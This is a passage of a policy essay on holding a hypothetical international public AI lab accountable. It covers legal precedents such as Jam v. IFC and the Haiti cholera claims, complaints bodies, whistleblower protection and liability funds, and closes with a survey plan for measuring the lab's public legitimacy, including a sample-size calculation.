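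A case in the United States is closer to the nurse's situation. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the plant's owner met environmental standards. Local people said that the plant had damaged their health and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without making sure the owner complied. In 2013 the IFC's own complaints office criticised its supervision of the project, but the residents received no compensation, so they sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters.

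The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the IFC had almost absolute immunity. In February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one. It held that international organisations have the same immunity foreign governments have today, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). People can sue foreign governments in American courts over some commercial activities, so the ruling looked like a breakthrough.

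The residents still lost. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of their complaint was the plant's operation in India. The judges reasoned that, without the plant, there would have been nothing wrong with the IFC's decision in Washington to pay out the loan. In April 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case a second time (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, 2022), and after seven years no court had decided whether the IFC was negligent.

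A lab's lawyers could make the same argument, since publishing a model in Europe harms nobody in Dhaka until somebody misuses it. The D.C. Circuit limited its ruling to this particular complaint, and European judges might disagree with it, but a lab's founders can settle the question in the treaty. Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) notes that an organisation's charter can always set a different level of immunity. The wording has to be precise, because American courts found that the IFC had not waived its immunity to this lawsuit even though its charter says that "actions may be brought" against it.

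### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010 UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where there had been a cholera outbreak. A contractor emptied the waste tanks at their camp, and sewage flowed into a river that people downstream used for water. By May 2016 the UN had recorded 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, according to *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016), a report by one of the UN's independent human rights experts.

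When 5,000 cholera victims filed claims against the UN in 2011, they had to ask for the standing claims commission that the UN's agreement with Haiti already required, according to their lawyers at IJDH (2020). They also asked for an apology, compensation and investment in clean water. More than a year later, the UN called the claims "not receivable" because they would require a review of political and policy matters. Alston found this wholly unconvincing, since careless waste disposal is an ordinary ground for an injury claim and the UN often handles negligence claims after traffic accidents.

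The victims then sued in New York. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity unless the UN expressly waives it "in any particular case", but also obliges the UN to provide a way of settling private claims. The victims argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity if it ignored this duty. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the UN was immune even if it had not fulfilled the duty.

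In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, a second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity years earlier by accepting liability for certain damage caused by peacekeepers, but they also lost. A promise to accept liability is therefore of little use to victims unless they can enforce it somewhere.

In December 2016, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's role in Haiti's cholera epidemic. Ban said in *Secretary-General Apologizes for United Nations Role in Haiti Cholera Epidemic* that the UN wanted about $400 million over two years and hoped governments would give it voluntarily. By the end of 2025, the UN's trust fund had received $21.9 million and had 56 cents left, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Some donors gave through other channels, so the total for Haiti was higher.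 The trust fund paid for health programmes and for projects in 43 communities, according to the UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Compensating the families of the dead would not have been impossibly expensive. In 1998 the UN General Assembly capped compensation for injuries and deaths in peacekeeping operations at $50,000 per person. Paying that much for every recorded death would have cost about $457 million, not much more than Ban was asking for. Alston also argued that the UN could have accepted responsibility and compensated victims without giving up its immunity. A lab could do the same, but it would need to set up the procedure and set aside the money before anything went wrong.

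### What the EU's courts can do

A joint undertaking cannot claim immunity in the EU's own courts, which can annul its decisions and order it to pay damages. Claimants do not have to be EU citizens.

Annulment is suited to people who dispute a decision the lab addressed to them, such as a researcher whose application for computing time it rejected. They have two months to bring a case. Anyone else usually has to show that the decision concerns them "directly and individually". Under *Plaumann*, a 1963 judgment, "individually" means that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else.

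Few victims of a widespread danger can pass this test. In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court of Justice rejected a challenge to the EU's climate targets by families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the court said this did not make them individually concerned. By the same reasoning, if publishing a model endangered every hospital in the world, probably none of them could challenge the decision. Annulment would also come too late if the lab had already published the weights.

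A claim for damages is more promising for the nurse, because she would have five years to bring it and would not need to show that she is individually concerned. She must prove that she suffered a real loss, that the lab committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect people like her, and that the breach directly caused the loss. Skipping a compulsory safety test might count as such a breach. Causation is harder to prove, because the lab would argue that the criminal caused the loss.

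The law that creates an EU body can make such claims easier. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to pay €2,000 to Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman. Europol had extracted data from his phones for the Slovak police, and newspapers later published some of his intimate messages. Kočner could not show who had leaked them, but he did not have to, because Europol's founding regulation makes the agency and the member state jointly liable for unlawful data processing. A lab's founding regulation could make the lab and its partners jointly liable if somebody stole dangerous weights from a shared system. Victims would then not have to show whose security had failed.

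### Bodies that stand in for courts

Several international bodies that are not courts hear complaints. They are cheaper to use than courts, and some can investigate before anyone has suffered harm, but they have less power over the institution the complaint is about.

| | Who can complain | What it can do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm | Investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, and report to its board | About 130 complaints in its first 25 years, with full investigations of roughly a quarter |
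| European Ombudsman | EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU | Inspect files, recommend changes and report to the European Parliament | Nearly 2,400 complaints and about 400 new inquiries in 2023 |
| UN Ombudsperson | People and organisations on the UN's sanctions list for ISIL and Al-Qaida | Recommend removal from the list | 108 completed cases by 2024 |

The World Bank created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam it was helping to fund in India. The panel's first case concerned another dam, Arun III in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from that project in 1995. But the panel cannot stop a project or award compensation, and it needs the Bank board's approval to investigate. It also judges the Bank only by the Bank's own policies, so a similar panel at an AI lab could do little if the lab's safety policy were too weak.

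EU institutions accept roughly four-fifths of the European Ombudsman's suggestions, a good record for an office that can only recommend. The nurse has no right to complain to the Ombudsman because she is not an EU citizen and lives outside the EU. However, the Ombudsman can open inquiries on her own initiative. Under a 2008 agreement with the European Investment Bank, the office uses this power to take up complaints from people outside the EU affected by the bank's projects. A lab could sign a similar agreement before it opens.

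#### How a court case produced the UN Ombudsperson

In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it suspected of supporting Al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets by regulation, without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. He could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the regulation. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled it as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his right to defend himself.

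Governments then faced a choice between obeying the Security Council and obeying their courts. In December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 governments on the sanctions committee reject it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012. Of the first 88 requests that completed the process, 65 succeeded (United Nations, 2021). By 2024 the office had completed 108 cases and had four pending (United Nations, 2024).

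This is an impressive record for a single official, but the office is fragile. It stood empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, so applicants had to wait. It also exists because governments had to implement the sanctions, which gave judges something to annul. A lab would probably never come under the same pressure from courts, because nobody has to implement a model release. Its founders would have to create a strong complaints body voluntarily.

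The most useful feature to copy is adoption by default. Any remedy the lab's complaints body recommended would take effect after 60 days unless, say, five of the seven governments voted in public to reject it. Opponents would then have to organise a majority and defend their decision, and the lab could not avoid the remedy by ignoring the report.

### Good procedure and democratic control

These bodies are examples of what the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart called global administrative law. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), they argued that international bodies increasingly make the kind of decisions that government agencies make at home, and that similar principles should apply to them. People affected by a decision should be able to see the relevant information and state their case. The body should give reasons, stay within its legal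 powers, avoid measures harsher than its aim requires, and allow independent review of its actions.

These principles would give the nurse's hospital protections that she does not have now: a chance to object before the release, a published answer to its objection, and an independent review if the lab ignored its own rules.

Good procedure cannot replace democratic control, as Schmidt argued about the EU, but a lab's managers may be tempted to treat it as a substitute. The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni warned in 2005 that procedural rules could lend respectability to institutions whose substantive rules still favour powerful states. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart were aware of this problem. They treated making global institutions democratic as a more ambitious aim than keeping officials within their instructions or protecting people's rights, and they did not claim that procedure alone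 could achieve it.

Chimni's warning matters most inside the member countries. A minister asked in the Sejm whether Poland wants a model should not be able to answer that the complaints body found no irregularities. The nurse has never had any democratic control over the lab, so she loses none by getting a hearing and a review. But she is still subject to thresholds that other people chose, which is a reason to let the complaints body criticise the lab's policies as well as enforce them.

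### Staff who report problems

The nurse will probably never learn that the lab skipped a test unless an employee tells somebody. Employees who do so take a considerable risk, especially at a treaty organisation, where they usually cannot sue their employer in a national court.

At a non-profit in the EU, a 2019 directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of many EU laws, now including the AI Act. They can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. If neither deals with the matter within a few months, or if the public is in imminent danger, they can go to the press. If the employer then dismisses them, it must prove it had another reason. A joint undertaking's staff have somewhat similar protection under EU staff rules, which oblige them to report serious wrongdoing.

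International organisations write their own rules and send employment disputes to special tribunals. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, for example, hears cases from CERN and more than 50 other organisations, and can cancel a dismissal or award compensation. These tribunals generally accept complaints only from staff and former staff. This limit would be a serious gap at an AI lab, where many of the people who know about a problem may be contractors like Waite and Kennedy or engineers on loan from a private partner.

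Even staff with a right to complain may get no remedy. James Wasserstrom, who worked for the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption in 2007. UN police then detained him and searched his home. The UN's Ethics Office decided that this was not retaliation. A UN tribunal sided with Wasserstrom in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000, but the appeals tribunal overturned the ruling in 2014, holding that staff could not challenge the Ethics Office's findings.

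A lab's statutes should protect everyone who works there, whoever pays them, and let them take secret material to the safety authority or the parliaments' joint committee without asking a manager. A tribunal outside the lab should be able to review every decision about retaliation and reinstate people. Someone whose report turns out to be wrong should keep this protection unless they knowingly lied.

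### The minimum for a founding text

A lab set up as a treaty organisation needs a waiver of immunity for defined harms. The waiver could cover death, injury and serious damage to essential services such as hospitals and power grids, while leaving the lab immune from lawsuits over its budget or research priorities. The treaty should state that the waiver applies to all future claims, so that members don't have to agree to it case by case. The waiver should cover people anywhere in the world, and harm that someone else caused more directly by misusing a model. It also has to let claimants collect damages, because immunity from lawsuits and immunity from the seizure of assets are legally separate. Computers running safety systems could stay protected from seizure.

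Every lab, whatever its legal form, needs a complaints body open to non-members. Anyone who has suffered harm, or has good reason to expect it, should be able to complain free of charge and in their own language. The body would need engineers and access to the lab's test records and user logs, since most complainants cannot investigate a model themselves. It should answer urgent complaints about a planned release before that release, and be able to ask the safety authority for a pause.

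The lab also needs money to pay successful claims. At €2 per GPU hour, 1 per cent of EFAI's annual resources is worth about €3.6 million. That would cover 72 payments of €50,000, but an attack on several hospitals could use it up in a day. Insurance could cover larger claims, although insurers may exclude the worst cases or charge too much for them. Member governments should therefore guarantee claims that insurance does not cover, up to a published limit.

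Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if the state was not careless. An international organisation can accept the same duty, as ESA has done. If the organisation does not pay within six months, the country that suffered the damage can claim from the organisation's members. Only governments can bring these claims, so a lab should also let individuals claim.

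Liability without fault would be harder to apply to AI than to satellites, because it is usually clear who owns a satellite that causes damage. It could also discourage the lab from publishing useful models, since even a harmless-looking one might help somebody commit a crime. A reasonable compromise is to make the lab pay without proof of fault only when an independent investigation finds that a model above the danger threshold probably contributed substantially to the harm. For less powerful models, claimants would have to show that the lab had been careless or had broken its own rules. Some victims would still get nothing because nobody could tell which model the attacker had used.

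## Finding out whether citizens accept the lab

Few citizens will ever complain about the lab or sit on one of its panels, and those who do will not be typical. Finding out what everyone else thinks requires surveys. These measure only perceived legitimacy, but ministers still need to know about it, preferably before an election.

### What surveys and experiments can show

Most surveys ask how much confidence people have in an institution, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, chose this question because it captures general faith in an institution, whether that faith comes from democracy, effectiveness or fairness. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, think confidence is not enough, because someone could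 be confident that Stalin's regime would do its job without thinking it used its authority properly. They asked people whether an institution should continue to make decisions. A lab can easily ask both questions.

Repeated surveys show how opinion changes and which groups differ, but they rarely show why. If confidence in EFAI rises in the year it starts publishing its votes, the cause might be the publication, a popular new model or a stronger economy.

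An experiment can separate these causes. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups. The first group reads that an outside authority can block EFAI's releases, and the second reads nothing about it. The groups should otherwise be similar, so if confidence averages 5.4 in the first and 5.0 in the second, reading about the authority probably caused the difference.

Researchers can also vary several features at once in a conjoint experiment. Participants choose between two imaginary institutions with randomly selected features, and the researchers count how often people choose an institution with each feature.

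In both kinds of experiment, participants react to a sentence they read a minute ago, whereas voters hear about an institution over months, often from politicians who disagree about it. The experiments also measure how much one feature matters, not whether people accept the institution as a whole.

### Evidence from existing international organisations

In late 2016, Dellmuth and colleagues tested six qualities of international organisations on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants read one sentence, for example that the IMF responds on time to financial crises, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. All six qualities raised confidence:

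| Quality | In how the organisation decides | In what it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open meetings: +0.43 | Stronger democracy at home: +0.53 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: +0.46 | Problems solved: +0.37 |
| Fair | Equal say: +0.26 | Benefits shared equally: +0.38 |

Procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and performance raised it by 0.43, so neither clearly mattered more. The effects are modest, as one would expect from a single sentence. Each participant read about only one quality at a time, so the experiment cannot show whether good results make up for bad procedure, which is what a lab's managers would most like to know.

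The sentences worked better in some cases than in others. Five of the six qualities significantly raised confidence in the IMF, two raised confidence in the UN's work on military conflicts, and none had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change. Some of the effect might come from reading anything pleasant about an organisation, but if that were the whole explanation, the sentences should have worked equally well everywhere.

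Anderson and colleagues also found that describing a climate institution as more powerful did not significantly change how legitimate people thought it was. In February 2016 they described a "Global Climate Conference" to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Some read that the conference decided by consensus and that their own parliament had to approve the result. Others read that a majority of countries could decide, that decisions took effect automatically, or both. Participants generally understood that the more powerful versions left their country with less control.

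This result gives founders who want majority voting only limited reassurance. In Germany, the data were compatible with anything from a three-point rise to a 15-point fall in the share of people who agreed that the conference served an important role, and a 15-point fall is large enough to worry a government. Nearly a quarter of the Americans who read about automatic decisions still misunderstood part of the description after two attempts. In both countries, people who believed their own government had no control considered the conference less legitimate, whichever version they had read.

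Bernauer and Gampfer, in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found larger effects by changing the rules partway through the study. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, so their sample did not represent any country's population. Gampfer (2013) reports in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* that adding an environmentalist, a scientist and a business representative to a delegation of officials barely changed people's ratings. But when the researchers announced that such representatives would lose their places the following year, ratings of the negotiations' transparency, representativeness and effectiveness fell dramatically. Ratings rose substantially when they announced that civil society would join.

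Part of this effect may come from the study's design, because the same people gave ratings twice and the researchers had just pointed out the change to them. Even so, EFAI should not give patients' groups a seat on a trial basis unless it expects to let them keep it, because taking the seat away might do more damage than never offering it.

The three studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. People barely changed their opinions of climate bodies in response to descriptions of how those bodies work, but they did change them in response to losing something. Stockholm University suggests that attitudes to climate organisations depend mostly on what people already believe. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues found that people who worried more about climate change considered the conference more legitimate under every set of rules. People who thought the conference democratic and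 effective also considered it more legitimate. That agrees with the experiment on the IMF and the UN, although a correlation cannot show which opinion came first.

Founders should not rely on their own impressions of what the public thinks. Between 2017 and 2019, political scientists interviewed 599 leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They compared the leaders' confidence in six organisations, including the UN, the IMF and the World Health Organization, with that of about 8,900 citizens. On a scale from 0 to 3, leaders averaged 1.8 and citizens 1.4. The gap was widest for senior officials, at 0.6, and narrowest for leaders of civil society groups, at 0.2. In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than leaders did.

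The leaders were not a random sample, so these figures are approximate. But the officials in EFAI's assembly will come from the group whose views differed most from the public's. The gap was also 0.4 for national governments, and people who distrusted their own government tended to distrust international organisations too. Confidence in a lab will therefore depend partly on how popular its member governments are, whatever the lab does.

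### Whom people trust with AI

Recent studies of AI are mostly about who should regulate it. The most useful is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between two hypothetical proposals at a time for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally.

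Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 percentage points. They preferred governments to companies and international to national rules by only about three points each.

These smaller preferences also varied by country. Germans, Britons, Americans and Chinese preferred governments to companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. People in five countries favoured international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants favoured national ones. Germany was the only founder of EFAI in the study, and Germans preferred safety, government and international cooperation. That is encouraging for EFAI, but a three-point preference for working internationally would not lead people to accept a lab they considered unsafe. Lundgren and Tallberg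 also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. A board of such people may accept more risk than the public it represents.

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The survey included 28,333 adults outside the United States, according to IT-Online. The median share across countries who trusted the EU was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The median for people's own country was 55 per cent (Pew Research Center, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

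Trust varied widely among EFAI's founders. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only about four in ten Italians did. In Poland, the figure was 61 per cent among people who liked the EU and 17 per cent among those who did not. In Germany, 43 per cent of supporters of the far-right AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78 per cent of everyone else. Many people may therefore use their opinion of the EU to judge a lab that the Commission helped to start.

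Comparisons between surveys need care. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese people each trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. But in Pew's survey, Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country, at 43 and 44 per cent. In another survey, reported by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The surveys' wording and dates differed, and either could explain the gap between 44 and 31 per cent.

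Scientists may have an advantage in gaining public trust. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* reports that people trust science and non-profits more than business and government, although trust in all four fell between 2024 and 2025. EFAI is a non-profit research lab, but people could equally see it as a government project or, because of its funders, a corporate one.

None of these studies measured what people think of an international public lab that builds AI, or of EFAI. People who trust the EU to regulate AI may not trust it to build AI.

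### Would people judge a lab differently?

Unlike a climate conference, a lab makes products that people can use. A Dutch nurse who finds EFAI's medical model helpful might come to trust the lab, or she might not know that EFAI made it. Phones across Europe use signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but most of their owners probably never think about who runs it. People can also like a model without thinking that the lab alone should decide what to release. Surveys should therefore ask about the models and the lab separately.

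People will also know little about a new lab. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that the sentences in their study may have affected confidence in the IMF more than in the UN because people knew less about the IMF. If so, early news about EFAI could change opinions considerably. The study used only positive sentences, and people generally react more strongly to negative ones, so news of a stolen model or a hidden test result could reduce confidence more than good publicity could restore it.

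Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who consider AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally care most about safety. Whether people were on the political left or right made no difference. Opinions of the lab will probably also depend on these beliefs about AI, and the lab's rules may not change those opinions much.

Anderson and colleagues found indifference to majority voting, which is the result least likely to carry over to an AI lab. A climate agreement can raise fuel prices, but its effects are slow and its aims are familiar. If EFAI's assembly voted four to three to release a dangerous model, people in the three outvoted countries might care a great deal about the voting rule.

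Before they finish the statutes, EFAI's founders could commission a conjoint experiment on the lab itself, with about 2,000 people in each founding country. It could vary who can block a release, whether companies have seats, how governments vote and whether the lab publishes its weights. The results would show which rules need the most explanation, but they should not decide every rule, because a lab needs an outside safety check even if most people don't care about one.

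### A monitoring plan

The first survey should take place before EFAI opens in spring 2027, because nobody can measure the starting point afterwards. The survey should then run in the same month every year, with a short extra survey after a major release or a serious incident.

The survey should cover all seven founding countries, two other EU countries whose taxpayers help fund the lab, and three countries outside the EU. Bangladesh could be one of these, although interviewers would need to visit people there who are not online. An independent institute should run it, choose the final wording and publish all the results, so that managers cannot drop an awkward question.

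| Question | Why ask it |
|---|---|
| Have you heard of EFAI, and who pays for it? | To separate informed opinions from guesses |
| How much confidence do you have in it, from 0 to 10? | To follow changes over time |
| How much do you have in your government, the EU, CERN and a large AI company? | To see whether a change is specific to the lab |
| Should it decide which models to release, even if you might disagree? | To test whether people accept its right to decide |
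| Is it open, useful and fair to all member countries? | To look for reasons behind the ratings |
| Have you used one of its models? | To compare users with everyone else |
| Should your country keep funding it? | To warn ministers before a budget vote |

Existing surveys could help. OECD (2026) reports that 40 per cent of people in 33 of its member countries have high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43 per cent have little or none. Against that benchmark, 45 per cent confidence in EFAI, which would look poor on its own, would be higher than most governments get. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the same survey covers how people view their government's use of AI. EFAI's founders could ask the OECD to add a question about publicly built AI.

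#### How many people to ask

Suppose half of Poles have confidence in EFAI, meaning that they give it at least 6 out of 10, and the founders want to notice if this share falls to 45 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. In the standard formula, these two choices become 1.96 and 0.84:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

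Each survey therefore needs about 1,560 people in Poland. This is more than the 385 needed for a five-point margin of error in a single survey, because both surveys contain random error and the founders want a good chance of noticing the fall.

The formula assumes a perfectly random sample. Real samples need weighting, which makes them less precise, so a reasonable allowance is to interview 50 per cent more people:

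| Change to detect | Perfectly random sample | With 50 per cent more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 580 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 2,340 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 6,530 |

Surveying 2,340 people in each of twelve countries would take about 28,000 interviews. At an illustrative €10 each, a yearly survey would cost €280,000, less than a thousandth of EFAI's annual resources. If the founders interviewed only 1,000 people per country to save money, they would miss a five-point fall more than half the time.

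Luxembourg is too small for most survey companies to find 2,340 willing people every year. With 1,000, the survey could reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more. Interviewing some of the same people each year would help, because comparing their answers with their earlier ones removes much of the random variation. But people who answer questions about EFAI every year may start reading about it, and then they no longer represent the public. To limit this, the survey could keep half the sample each year and replace the rest.

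Comparing average scores also gets more from the same interviews. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, a perfectly random sample of about 460 people is enough to detect a fall of half a point on the scale from 0 to 10.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of countries surveyed. With seven founding countries and a 5 per cent risk in each, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will show a "significant" change in a given year even if opinion has not changed in any of them. The assembly should therefore wait for a second survey before it treats a small fall as real, unless the fall follows an obvious cause such as a serious incident.

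### Warning signs

High approval can rest on ignorance. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share of any country surveyed, but only 14 per cent had heard a lot about AI, according to The Living Library. They may have good reasons to trust their government, but few can have based their answer on its record with AI.

People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. A lab's survey could include an invented institute, and should always offer "don't know" as an answer. If the invented institute scores almost as well as EFAI, EFAI's score means very little.

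The survey should separately report the opinions of people who know something about the lab, although these results will be much less precise. If only a fifth of Poles have heard of EFAI, a sample of 2,340 includes about 470 of them, and the smallest change the survey could detect among them is about 11 points. A cheaper test is to give half of all participants a short, balanced description of the lab and its risks before they rate it. If approval is ten points lower in that half than in the other, the lab will probably lose its popularity the first time it gets bad press.

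Approval that stays the same after a serious incident is also a bad sign if most people haven't heard about the incident. The extra survey should ask respondents whether they have. If the lab published its warning on time and hardly anyone noticed, it needs a better way to reach people.

A wide gap in approval between supporters of different parties can threaten the lab's funding even if the average is high. If 80 per cent of government supporters in a member country and 30 per cent of opposition supporters have confidence in EFAI, a change of government could end the country's membership. A gap between countries can also threaten funding, since Italian ministers will find it hard to defend a lab that is popular only in Germany and the Netherlands.

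Each year, the survey can check whether falling confidence in EFAI reflects a general loss of faith in international organisations, as managers may claim. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found no long-term decline in that faith. If confidence in EFAI falls by eight points while confidence in the EU and national governments falls by two, most of the fall is specific to the lab. The assembly should then have to explain in public, within 90 days, what it thinks went wrong and what it will change. The director's pay should never depend on the confidence score, because publicity is the cheapest way to raise it.
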